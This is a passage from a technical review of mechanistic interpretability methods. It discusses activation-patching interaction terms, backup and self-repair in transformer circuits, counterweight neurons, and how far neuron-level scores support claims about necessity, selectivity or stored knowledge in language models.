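Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that these always differ by an interaction term, $D(n) = G(n) + I(n)$, where

$$I(n) = m(x) + m(x') - m(x;\,n\leftarrow n(x')) - m(x';\,n\leftarrow n(x)).$$

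This is the sum of the two ordinary runs minus the sum of the two patched runs. The OR and AND models from earlier give these values:

| Model | Neuron | Drop from inserting | Gain from restoring | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $a$ | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| AND | $a$ | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Either | $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For $a$, the identity is 0 = 2 − 2 in the OR model and 2 = 0 + 2 in the AND model. The interaction is negative when a neuron matters less with the rest of the model in its original state, as in the OR model, where $b$ can produce the same output without $a$, and positive when it matters more, as in the AND model, where $a$ has no effect without $b$.

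Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the restoring gain as the effect that flows purely through the component, and the inserting drop as that effect plus an interaction. Like the names "pure" and "total", this description depends on which prompt is the baseline. If we swap the two prompts, $I$ stays the same, but the drop and the gain change places and reverse sign, so the interaction now appears to be included in the other form.

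When the model after the component is smooth, the interaction has a formula that shows what controls its size:

$$I = \delta_n^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $\delta_n$ is the difference between what the component adds to the residual stream on the two prompts, and $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the difference in everything else in the stream at that point. $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how curved the rest of the computation is.

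The interaction is zero if either the component's output or everything else is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the later layers add the two contributions, as they do for $c$. A neuron in the last layer at the last token position comes close to this second case, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

### How far the two rankings disagree

For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between inserting and restoring scores was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement and 0.603 on gender bias. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 on indirect-object identification (IOI), the task with the repeated name.

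Those figures mix differences between tasks with differences between prompts, but a comparison within GPT-2 small separates the two. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. The model and the original sentences were the same, so the counterfactual prompts account for the gap. This is expected from the formula, because a counterfactual prompt that changes less of the residual stream makes $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the activations of six heads gradually towards their counterfactual values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

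Choosing prompts just to keep the interaction small would be a mistake. When the names are swapped, the heads that detect a repeated name drop out of the inserting ranking, and the two rankings then agree partly because those heads appear in neither.

The size of the interaction also matters when researchers test new circuit-finding methods. They sometimes use small transformers compiled from a known program, because the right answer is then certain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. The compiler, Tracr, stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so different contributions rarely mix. A method could therefore score well on these models and still fail on a trained language model, where components interact much more.

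### What carries over to single neurons

These correlations are all for attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote their proof for heads and whole MLP blocks, but $D = G + I$ is simple algebra and holds for anything we can patch. The curvature formula also applies to MLP neurons, because they add their output to the residual stream as heads do. For a neuron, $\delta_n$ is its change in activation times its output vector.

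Single neurons' interactions are small in absolute terms, but they can be large relative to the neurons' effects, which are also small. For a small change in activation, the drop and the gain are close to their attribution-patching estimates, which multiply the change by the gradient on the original prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, respectively. Halving the change halves both estimates and the difference between them, so the interaction stays about the same as a share of the effect. That share depends on how much the gradient differs between the two prompts, which depends on the rest of the model's activity. A neuron with a small effect can therefore still have a large drop relative to its gain, or the reverse.

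The difference between the two estimates gives a rough interaction score for every neuron in the model, though errors from attribution patching carry over into the score. This work does not test how strongly the two rankings of MLP neurons agree in a real model. The correlation of 0.996 for agreement heads is encouraging, but it was not measured on agreement neurons.

### Patching several components together

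If two components $A$ and $B$ each have a known effect, the effect of patching both is

$$D(A,B) = D(A) + D(B) + X(A,B),$$

where $X$ is the interaction between them. With more components there is one such term for every group of two or more. Twenty neurons have 190 pairs and more than a million groups in all, and no single-neuron measurement reveals any of these terms.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small using prompts of the form *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*, which the model should complete with a later year. The metric is the mean logit of the two-digit endings above 32 minus the mean logit of the others. They ablated each early MLP block by replacing its output with its mean over prompts where the starting year ended in 01.

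| Ablated | Drop in the metric |
|---|---|
| MLP1 | 0.374 |
| MLP2 | 0.517 |
| Sum of the separate drops | 0.891 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 together | 1.107 |

The interaction is 0.216, so the pair's joint effect is about a quarter larger than the sum of the separate effects. The pattern was the same when the replacement values came from individual prompts instead of a mean. This result is better evidence of interaction than the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 in the gender-bias study, because a logit difference doesn't inflate joint effects the way a probability ratio does.

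Other pairs interact in the opposite direction. Ablating MLP0 and MLP1 together causes a drop 0.286 smaller than the sum of their separate drops. One would expect this if MLP1 relies on the output of MLP0, because ablating MLP0 alone would already remove part of the input MLP1 uses.

Interactions can reverse the sign of a group's effect. On IOI, the known circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been ablated, also ablating these heads raises the logit difference by about 1.08. Describing them as helpful or harmful therefore requires specifying which other components are active.

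### Why the top of a ranking can miss backups

In the OR model, scoring neurons by inserting ranks $c$ first and gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 0. Choosing one neuron at a time and remeasuring the others after each choice doesn't help, because $a$ and $b$ still score 0 after $c$ is patched. Only patching $a$ and $b$ together reveals their contribution.

Something similar happens with the IOI circuit. In this circuit, *name mover* heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), who described the circuit, found eight backup heads by ablating the name movers and looking for other heads that then had a noticeable direct effect on the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all of these heads one at a time, using counterfactual prompts with three new names. These are some of their results, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets:

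| Head | Role in the circuit | Gain from restoring | Drop from inserting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.48 (4th) | 0.11 (20th) | −0.37 |
| L9H0 | backup | 0.08 (12th) | −0.02 (128th) | −0.10 |
| L5H5 | detects repetition | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | +1.06 |

A top-26 list based on inserting would omit L9H0 and rank the strongest name mover well down the list. Restoring ranks both higher but shows almost no effect for L5H5. L5H5 helps later heads identify the repeated name, and restoring it alone in a sentence with no repeated name has very little effect. Using both rankings identifies more of the circuit than using either alone.

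A negative interaction is not enough to identify which component a head backs up. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers together, the effect of L10H10 barely changed. L10H2 has only a small interaction with the rest of the model (−0.07), but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after this ablation. Another backup head, L11H2, went from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Finding these relationships requires patching components in groups.

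Testing every group of neurons is infeasible, since the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small form about 680 million pairs at a single token position. A faster approach is to hold the highest-ranked neurons at their counterfactual values and score all the others again. With attribution patching, this takes only a few extra passes per prompt pair. It finds backups for the neurons already on the list, but it would miss $a$ and $b$ if the list contained only $c$, which is a reason to include neurons from the restoring ranking as well. Arora and colleagues used a similar completeness test and found little sign of backups for their 200 agreement neurons.

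### The Hydra effect

The backup in the OR model does the same thing whether or not $a$ is working. Researchers have also found components that change their output when an earlier component is ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The first was the layer's direct effect, which they define as what it adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was the change in that logit when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation reduced the logit by less than the direct effect. One would expect it to reduce the logit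 by at least that much, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

Researchers ablated one layer and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In their examples, when they ablated an attention layer, another attention layer slightly further on contributed more to the answer, and the late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest across the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

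A single ablation can't distinguish erasure from self-repair, as two toy circuits show. Suppose an early component writes $x$, which normally equals some signal $u$. In the *erasure* circuit, a later component always writes $-x$, so the output is 0 with or without the early component. In the *self-repair* circuit, the later component writes nothing when $x = u$ but writes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the output is always $u$. Ablating the early component changes the output in neither circuit, even though that component normally produces the whole output in the self-repair circuit and never affects it in the erasure circuit.

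The study also showed that compensation can develop without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes backup heads to develop, but DeepMind had trained the model in this study without it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that parts of a network might occasionally break during ordinary training, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

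### Normalisation and erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one type of prompt, which is a large and unusual disturbance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead, using up to a million tokens per model. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

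$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. From this, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

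One is the divisor in the final normalisation step, through which entropy neurons also act. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, because the head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of it. The divisor then falls from $S$ to $S'$, and the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{direct effect}\big).$$

Suppose the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the divisor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has changed its behaviour. If the metric were a logit difference of 2 instead of a logit of 10, the same change in the divisor would repair only 0.03, so the measured repair depends on the metric.

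Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, which they treat as a rough indication. They describe this figure in some places as a share of the repair and in others as a share of the head's direct effect. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero shrank the normalisation divisor on every token they examined, while replacing it with output from other text did so on 91% of them.

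The other mechanism is erasure by individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net effect of 0.3. If we ablate the head, the neuron also stops subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Because the head's direct effect was 1, the remaining 0.7 appears to have been repaired. In Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

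These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some in one direction and some in the other, so their changes largely cancelled out.

Erasure is less of a problem for measuring indirect effects than it sounds. In the example, the head changes the output by 0.3, and inserting and restoring both give 0.3. Its direct effect of 1 is misleading because it ignores the neuron's response. A true backup is more of a problem, since in the OR model inserting gives 0 for a neuron that can supply two points by itself.

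Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which they present as speculative. Each layer may improve a draft of the answer held in the residual stream, so if one head doesn't do a task, the result is missing from the stream and a later head adds it. Consistent with this, some heads write less towards the answer when the experimenter adds the heads' own output to their input, as if the task were already complete. However, the researchers' impression was that later heads don't compensate for the loss of heads that perform basic operations, such as copying information from the previous token.

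### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation after all. They say the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model, and ablation only removes what they were counteracting, as in the erasure example. Their study intervenes on MLP neurons, so it is more directly relevant to neuron scores than the work on heads and layers.

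The researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers kept only pairs for which the model got both statements right, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. Their metric, the verdict margin, is the mean logit of words such as *True* minus the mean logit of words such as *False*. The sign is reversed for false statements, so a positive margin always means a correct answer.

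In each model, one or two *core* neurons were found to support the correct verdict. These neurons were then given the activations they have on the partner statement.

| Model | Core neurons | Margin, summed over both statements | After swapping the core | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L18/N11065 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | L28/N2046, L33/N4294 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
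| Qwen2.5 7B | L22/N13149, L24/N14758 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | L20/N14286, L19/N8228 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

The share is the fall in the summed margin divided by its original value. Its natural maximum is 200% rather than 100%, because swapping every activation would make the model call the true statement false and the false one true. In Llama, the summed margin would then go from 7.78 to −7.78, a fall of twice its original size. The core neurons therefore carry 26–28% of the total effect in the sense used for the AIE, about half the reported figure. This also explains why the average verdict stays correct after the core neurons are swapped, since the swap should reverse it only if they carried more than half of the total effect.

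Even a quarter of the total effect is a great deal for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand.

#### Putting ablations on one scale

To see how later components respond, Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's activation in steps. Let $\mu$ be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements. At dose $\lambda$, they set it to

$$v = \mu + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big[n(x) - n(x')\big].$$

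At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its original activation, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its activation from the partner statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between them. Doses below −1 push the activation past the partner statement's value.

Any other ablation of the neuron also corresponds to some dose. These are the doses that result from setting a neuron to zero:

| Activation on original | Activation on partner | Dose when set to zero |
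|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | −9 |

Zeroing leaves the first neuron unchanged, gives the second exactly its counterfactual value, and pushes the third far past its own. Zeroing the same neuron on many prompts therefore changes its activation by a different amount on each one. This could explain some of the variation between prompts in earlier studies of self-repair.

#### Counterweights and relays

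Ahmad and colleagues next chose later directions to measure, selecting those whose output vectors raise or lower the logits of words about truth or falsity, such as *true*, *fake* and *wrong*. Most were MLP neurons, and the others were directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks.

For each dose, they measured a direction's contribution to the verdict by giving it the value it takes on the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. In the run that supplied this value, they moved the core by the same amount in the opposite direction. They modelled the contribution of direction $r$ as a straight line,

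$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the contribution depends on the core and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't. The intercept could differ between true and false statements, but the slope could not. They call a direction with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One counterweight, Gemma's L38/N7088, promotes the word *wrong*. It contributed −2.1 to the summed margin in the intact model and +1.1 after the full swap. Its contribution changed sign because it still opposed the core, which was now pushing towards the wrong verdict.

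A reliable slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but the response may not be linear. The researchers tested this with doses of ½ and −½, which they left out when fitting the lines. The lines predicted the contributions at these doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range, and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Both doses lie between ones used in the fit, so this shows only that the response is smooth and roughly linear, and a gentle curve might fit just as well. Beyond the full swap, the response levelled off.

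In the models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the later directions by more than the sum of their separate effects. The two neurons therefore interact, and the line describes the response to changing them together.

The more closely the core's output vector aligned with a direction's reading weights, the steeper that direction's slope tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.73 over all 81 directions). The alignment predicted the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it shows that these directions are connected to the core but doesn't specifically predict compensation.

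### One explanation or several?

Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that erasure accounts for much of the response on their task. Many of the directions pushed against the verdict before any intervention, and they did so steadily less as the core's signal weakened. A component that switched on only after serious damage would have stayed flat and then risen. The same directions also responded in the base versions of the models, so instruction tuning didn't create the effect. About half of the 31 directions compared across interventions came to push toward the verdict under every method, including a perturbation the researchers trained separately.

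But an ordinary backup can also produce a straight line with a negative slope, so such a line doesn't prove opposition. In the OR model with $a$ as the core, the activation of $a$ on the original prompt is $(1+\lambda)/2$ at dose $\lambda$. The OR term stays at 2 when $b$ is 1, and is $1+\lambda$ when $b$ is at its counterfactual value of 0. So $b$ contributes $2 - (1+\lambda) = 1 - \lambda$, an exact straight line, although $b$ never opposes $a$ or changes its own activation. The erasure neuron that subtracts 0.7 times its input also gives a straight line, $-0.7\lambda$.

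| | Intact ($\lambda = 1$) | Halfway ($\lambda = 0$) | Full swap ($\lambda = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure neuron | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Backup in the OR model | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The contribution in the intact model distinguishes the two explanations. Gemma's L38/N7088 fits the erasure pattern, as do several of the strongest counterweights in Qwen and Mistral. In Llama, most of the contributions started so close to zero that either explanation would fit.

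The same ambiguity affects the test on GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to ten heads in the IOI circuit and found that seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured examples of both patterns. L11H2 lowered the logit difference in the intact model and raised it after the name movers were ablated, which looks like opposition. L10H2 raised it slightly in the intact model and more after the ablation, which looks like a backup.

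Normalisation is a separate cause of compensation. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, and rescaling can't change a component's effect from opposing to supporting. Rushing and Nanda estimate around 30%, but they ablated whole attention heads and measured the logit of one token, so the lower figure doesn't refute theirs. Ablating a single neuron usually changes the size of the residual stream much less than ablating a head, so normalisation may matter less for neurons.

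The named counterweights also restored only part of the margin that the intervention had removed: 6% to 11% in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11% to 27% in the base versions. McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% isn't directly comparable, because it comes from ablating whole layers and counts the responses of all later layers. Still, the study doesn't account for self-repair on that scale.

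The claim of a single explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Rushing and Nanda had already described neurons that oppose a component less when that component is ablated. Ahmad and colleagues add a controlled way to measure this and show that the response is close to linear on average. They used one main task with a fixed template and read the answer at one token, so their result is compatible with the varied responses that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

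The result is also limited because they chose directions whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth. They acknowledge that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to that choice. This selection would have missed a neuron that compensates in a less obvious way. Measuring a random sample of later neurons on several tasks would show how common counterweights are.

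## What a score shows about a neuron's role

Researchers often draw stronger conclusions from a high AIE than the measurement supports. For example, calling a neuron the gender neuron because patching it shifts the balance between *he* and *she* suggests that the model needs the neuron, that the neuron does nothing else and that it represents gender. Each of these claims requires its own experiment. Mueller and colleagues also warn that finding influential components is not enough to understand a mechanism.

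| Claim | Does a high AIE support it? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron carried part of the difference between the prompts | Yes, for this metric and kind of prompt | Exact patches on new pairs, and joint patches with other neurons in its layer |
| The behaviour needs the neuron | Only weakly | Ablating it and counting errors, with matched random neurons for comparison |
| The neuron is enough to produce the behaviour | Partly, in the restoring form | Setting its activation on unrelated prompts |
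| The neuron serves only this behaviour | No | The same intervention on other behaviours |
| The neuron stores the knowledge | No | Editing its weights, asking related questions, and comparing with edits elsewhere |
| The neuron stands for a concept | No | Checking what activates it in ordinary text, and patching it there |

### Carrying part of the difference between two prompts

This claim is almost the definition of the indirect effect, and exact patches on new pairs can confirm the score. But other neurons may cancel the effect in an ordinary run. Suppose two neurons in the same MLP block both go from 0 to 1 when *nurse* becomes *man*. Patched separately, they have indirect effects of +0.5 and −0.5 on the logit difference, so both rank highly. But if they always change together, their outputs cancel, and the pair contributes nothing to the difference between the prompts. Patching both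 neurons at once would show this.

### Whether the behaviour needs the neuron

A neuron can have a high inserting score even though the model gives the same answer after the patch. If a patch moves the logit difference from −2.0 to −1.5, *she* still has the higher logit. To test whether a behaviour needs a neuron, the experimenter has to remove the neuron's contribution and see whether the model fails.

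Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, ran such a test on six language models with extra medical training. They ranked MLP neurons by the effect of a weight edit instead of by AIE. The edit sets every entry of a neuron's output vector to the same size but keeps each entry's sign, so $(2, -4, 0.6)$ becomes $(2.2, -2.2, 2.2)$. For each neuron, they measured how much the edit reduced the logit margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one on MedQA, a set of medical questions with four options. They called a neuron an "anchor" if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average for random neurons. They then set all of a model's anchors to their mean activations at once and measured accuracy on MedQA and two other medical benchmarks.

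| Model | Anchors | MedQA accuracy before | MedQA accuracy after | Change on MedMCQA (points) | Change on PubMedQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 66 | 62.1% | 47.9% | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| BioMed-L3 | 64 | 73.3% | 60.8% | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| AlphaMed-8B | 64 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Meditron | 64 | 60.4% | 47.1% | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 43 | 69.6% | 57.5% | −5.0 | −0.4 |
| AFM-OpenMed | 38 | 50.8% | 44.6% | +1.6 | −0.4 |

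Ablating 64 neurons lowered MedQA accuracy by 6 to 28 points. Shreyas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ablate random sets of neurons for comparison, so some of the drop might occur with any 64 neurons. They did use random neurons as a baseline for the weight edit, but edited them one at a time and didn't match them to the anchors by layer.

The other benchmarks partly substitute for the missing control. MedMCQA also has four options per question, and general damage to the model should have lowered its scores too. In AlphaMed-8B, ablation lowered the MedQA score by 28.4 points but did not lower the MedMCQA score. MedQA questions may still simply be easier to disrupt. Ablating random neurons from the same layers, with activations moved by a similar amount, would test that.

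Even without this problem, the anchors would be only partly necessary. Guessing gives 25% on MedQA, so AlphaMed-8B lost about 61% of its advantage over guessing. The result also applies to the anchors as a group, not to each one. The researchers estimate that up to 18% of the anchors in some models and 27% in others could have been selected by chance.

The study also shows why a change in margin isn't enough to conclude that a neuron helps or hurts performance. In MedGemma and BioMed-L3, editing individual anchors increased the average margin on PubMedQA questions that the models had answered correctly, but ablating all the anchors did not improve accuracy.

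### Whether the neuron is enough

A high restoring score is some evidence that a neuron is enough to produce the behaviour, but the counterfactual prompt already contains almost everything else the behaviour needs. For example, the sentence about a man has the same verb, structure and need for a pronoun as the original. A stronger test is to set the neuron's activation on an unrelated prompt and see whether the behaviour appears.

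Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tried to steer a model's text towards concepts such as Paris. Fixing the activation of the single MLP neuron most selective for a concept made the text worse without bringing in the concept. Adding a direction to the residual stream did bring in the concept, for example by turning a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent.

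These neurons were chosen by when they were active, so a neuron with a high AIE might do better. This method also made the neurons look more selective than they were. In a representative model, the gap between a neuron's responses to its concept and to other text was about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to choose the neurons, but only about 2 on new examples.

Groups of neurons can be more effective than single neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons whose activations in one language barely overlap with their activations in others. To switch the language of a model's output, the researchers moved the activations of the old language's neurons to their average over other languages, and those of the new language's neurons to their average in the new language. They compared English neurons whose average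 activation on English text was positive with those whose average was negative.

| English neurons moved | Switched into English | Switched from English to the intended language |
|---|---|---|
| 68 with positive averages | 96% | 15% |
| 68 with negative averages | 43% | 76% |

Intervening on the positive neurons is very effective at making the model start writing in English but much less effective at making it stop. A researcher who tested only for starting would conclude that these neurons control whether the model writes in English, while one who tested only for stopping might conclude that they hardly matter. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the English neurons, because the procedure also changes neurons for the other language.

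### Whether the neuron serves only this behaviour

An AIE measured on gendered pronouns does not show what the neuron does in French text or computer code. Mueller and colleagues list selectivity, which means explaining only the behaviour of interest, as one of four criteria for a good causal explanation. The others are sparsity, generality and faithfulness. The paper notes that researchers rarely measure selectivity, because they assume that a small and faithful set of components will also be selective.

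In the language-neuron study, researchers replaced the activations of each target language's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with their average over six other languages. This raised the loss on the target language by 1.198 on average, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 70%. The loss on the other languages rose by only 0.006.

The researchers had selected neurons whose activations differ a lot between languages, so replacing those activations changes them a lot. Changing any neurons' activations that much might do similar damage. To check, the researchers took the same number of unselected neurons from each layer and shifted each one's activation by as many standard deviations as that of the selected neuron it stood in for, usually about two.

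| Neurons moved | Loss increase on the target language | Loss increase on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random, moved equally far | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The random neurons did about 1% as much damage to the target language as the selected neurons did, and damaged the other languages just as much. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage to the target language was 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the random ones. The size of the displacement therefore doesn't explain the result.

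Matching neurons by how many standard deviations they move is an imperfect control, because the same number can change the residual stream by different amounts if one neuron has a longer output vector or a wider range of activations. Matching the length of $(h'_j - h_j)\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}$ would be a stricter control, though a hundredfold difference in scores would be hard to explain by these factors.

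The researchers also patched the gate value, before the model multiplies it by the neuron's other factor. When they instead used the product to select and patch neurons, the ratio of damage on target languages to damage on other languages fell from 274 to 97 on Wikipedia text, though the selected neurons were still highly specific.

#### An audit of 17 models

The evidence is less clear-cut across a wider range of models. Wu, Zhao and Chen studied 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons for Chinese and for English by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss. They then set the top neurons for one language to zero and measured the loss on 44 new sentences in each language.

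The study tested for a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Here it requires that removing the neurons for either language, Chinese or English, hurts that language more than the other. Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more in all 17 models, but the corresponding effect for English neurons was statistically significant in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

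Requiring both halves to hold guards against the possibility that one language is more fragile than the other. If any damage to a model hurts Chinese more than English, the Chinese half will hold even with randomly chosen neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore also added the two differences, which cancels out a constant difference in fragility. The sum was positive in all 17 models.

A positive sum is still weaker evidence than it appears, because the two ablations may differ in strength. Suppose one ablation raises the Chinese loss by 10 and the English loss by 1, and a second raises them by 5 and 0.5. Both raise the Chinese loss ten times as much as the English loss, so neither targets a language more than the other does. But if we call the first the Chinese ablation and the second the English one, and subtract the other language's increase from the named language's, the differences are +9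 and −4.5, and their sum is positive. The reported differences for Llama 3.1 70B, +8.8 and −4.2, have a similar pattern. Its neurons may still be language-specific, but the positive sum alone doesn't establish that.

The result also depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons. When they ranked them by the difference in activation between the languages, without the gradient, the English half became significant in seven of the nine models, and the Chinese half failed in two. A neuron can be very active in a language without having much effect on the loss, so the two rankings select different neurons.

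How specific a neuron appears also depends on which alternatives a study includes. In the language-neuron study, 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with other languages. Patching 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the Chinese loss by 1.24 and the Japanese loss by 0.92. An experiment that compared Chinese only with English could have labelled these neurons as specific to Chinese.

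### Whether the neuron stores knowledge

A neuron may have a high AIE on a factual question because its weights supply the answer, or because it passes on an answer that earlier layers supplied. In both cases its activation changes with the prompt and affects the output, so a high score doesn't show which role the neuron plays.

The idea that a few neurons store a fact became prominent in 2022, when Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons". They used integrated gradients to trace each fact, such as the capital of Canada, to two to five MLP neurons. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely but left other words largely unaffected.

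In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They had BERT, a model that fills in missing words, choose between *this* or *that* and *these* or *those* before a noun. The search repeatedly found one neuron for singular nouns and another for plural nouns. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of *these* or *those* with a noun. By the original standard, both are knowledge neurons, although they concern a grammatical rule rather than a fact.

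Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as *these*, *both* and *several* less likely and most singular ones more likely. But the effect reflected how often words occur together as well as grammar. The probability of *scattered* also fell, although it can precede a singular noun, as in *scattered rioting*. Suppressing the neurons rarely changed the model's answer. On the main test, it lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop on any version of the task.

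Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons to change a fact produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge, and that people can often interpret these patterns.

The experiments support part of this conclusion. They show that the search doesn't pick out a special kind of neuron for facts and that the neurons it finds usually can't determine the answer alone. But a fact could be spread over many neurons, with each of the selected ones holding a small part. Weak effects from two neurons are evidence against the claim that the fact is stored in those two, but weaker evidence about whether MLP blocks store facts at all.

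#### Finding a fact and editing it

Editing a model's weights seems a more direct test of where the model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues developed both causal tracing and ROME, which changes a fact by editing the down-projection of one MLP block. They used causal tracing to choose the layers to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

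Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and then used ROME to replace the correct answer with a false one, trying nine different layers. Their measure of success is how much the edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

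If an edit raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91, the score is 0.81/0.9, or 0.9.

At layer 6, the default layer for ROME edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

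These figures need care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so a better choice of layer had little room to improve it. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and the tracing effect never explained more than 3.2 percentage points of additional variance. It explained the most when the editing task closely copied causal tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings.

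Hase and colleagues infer that tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. They suggest that information accumulates over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer may override what the other layers contribute.

They tested whole layers, but the same reasoning applies to a single neuron. If editing a neuron's weights changes a fact the model states, the edit may have added new information instead of replacing what was there. The edit's success is evidence about that neuron only if the same edit works less well on neurons with low scores.

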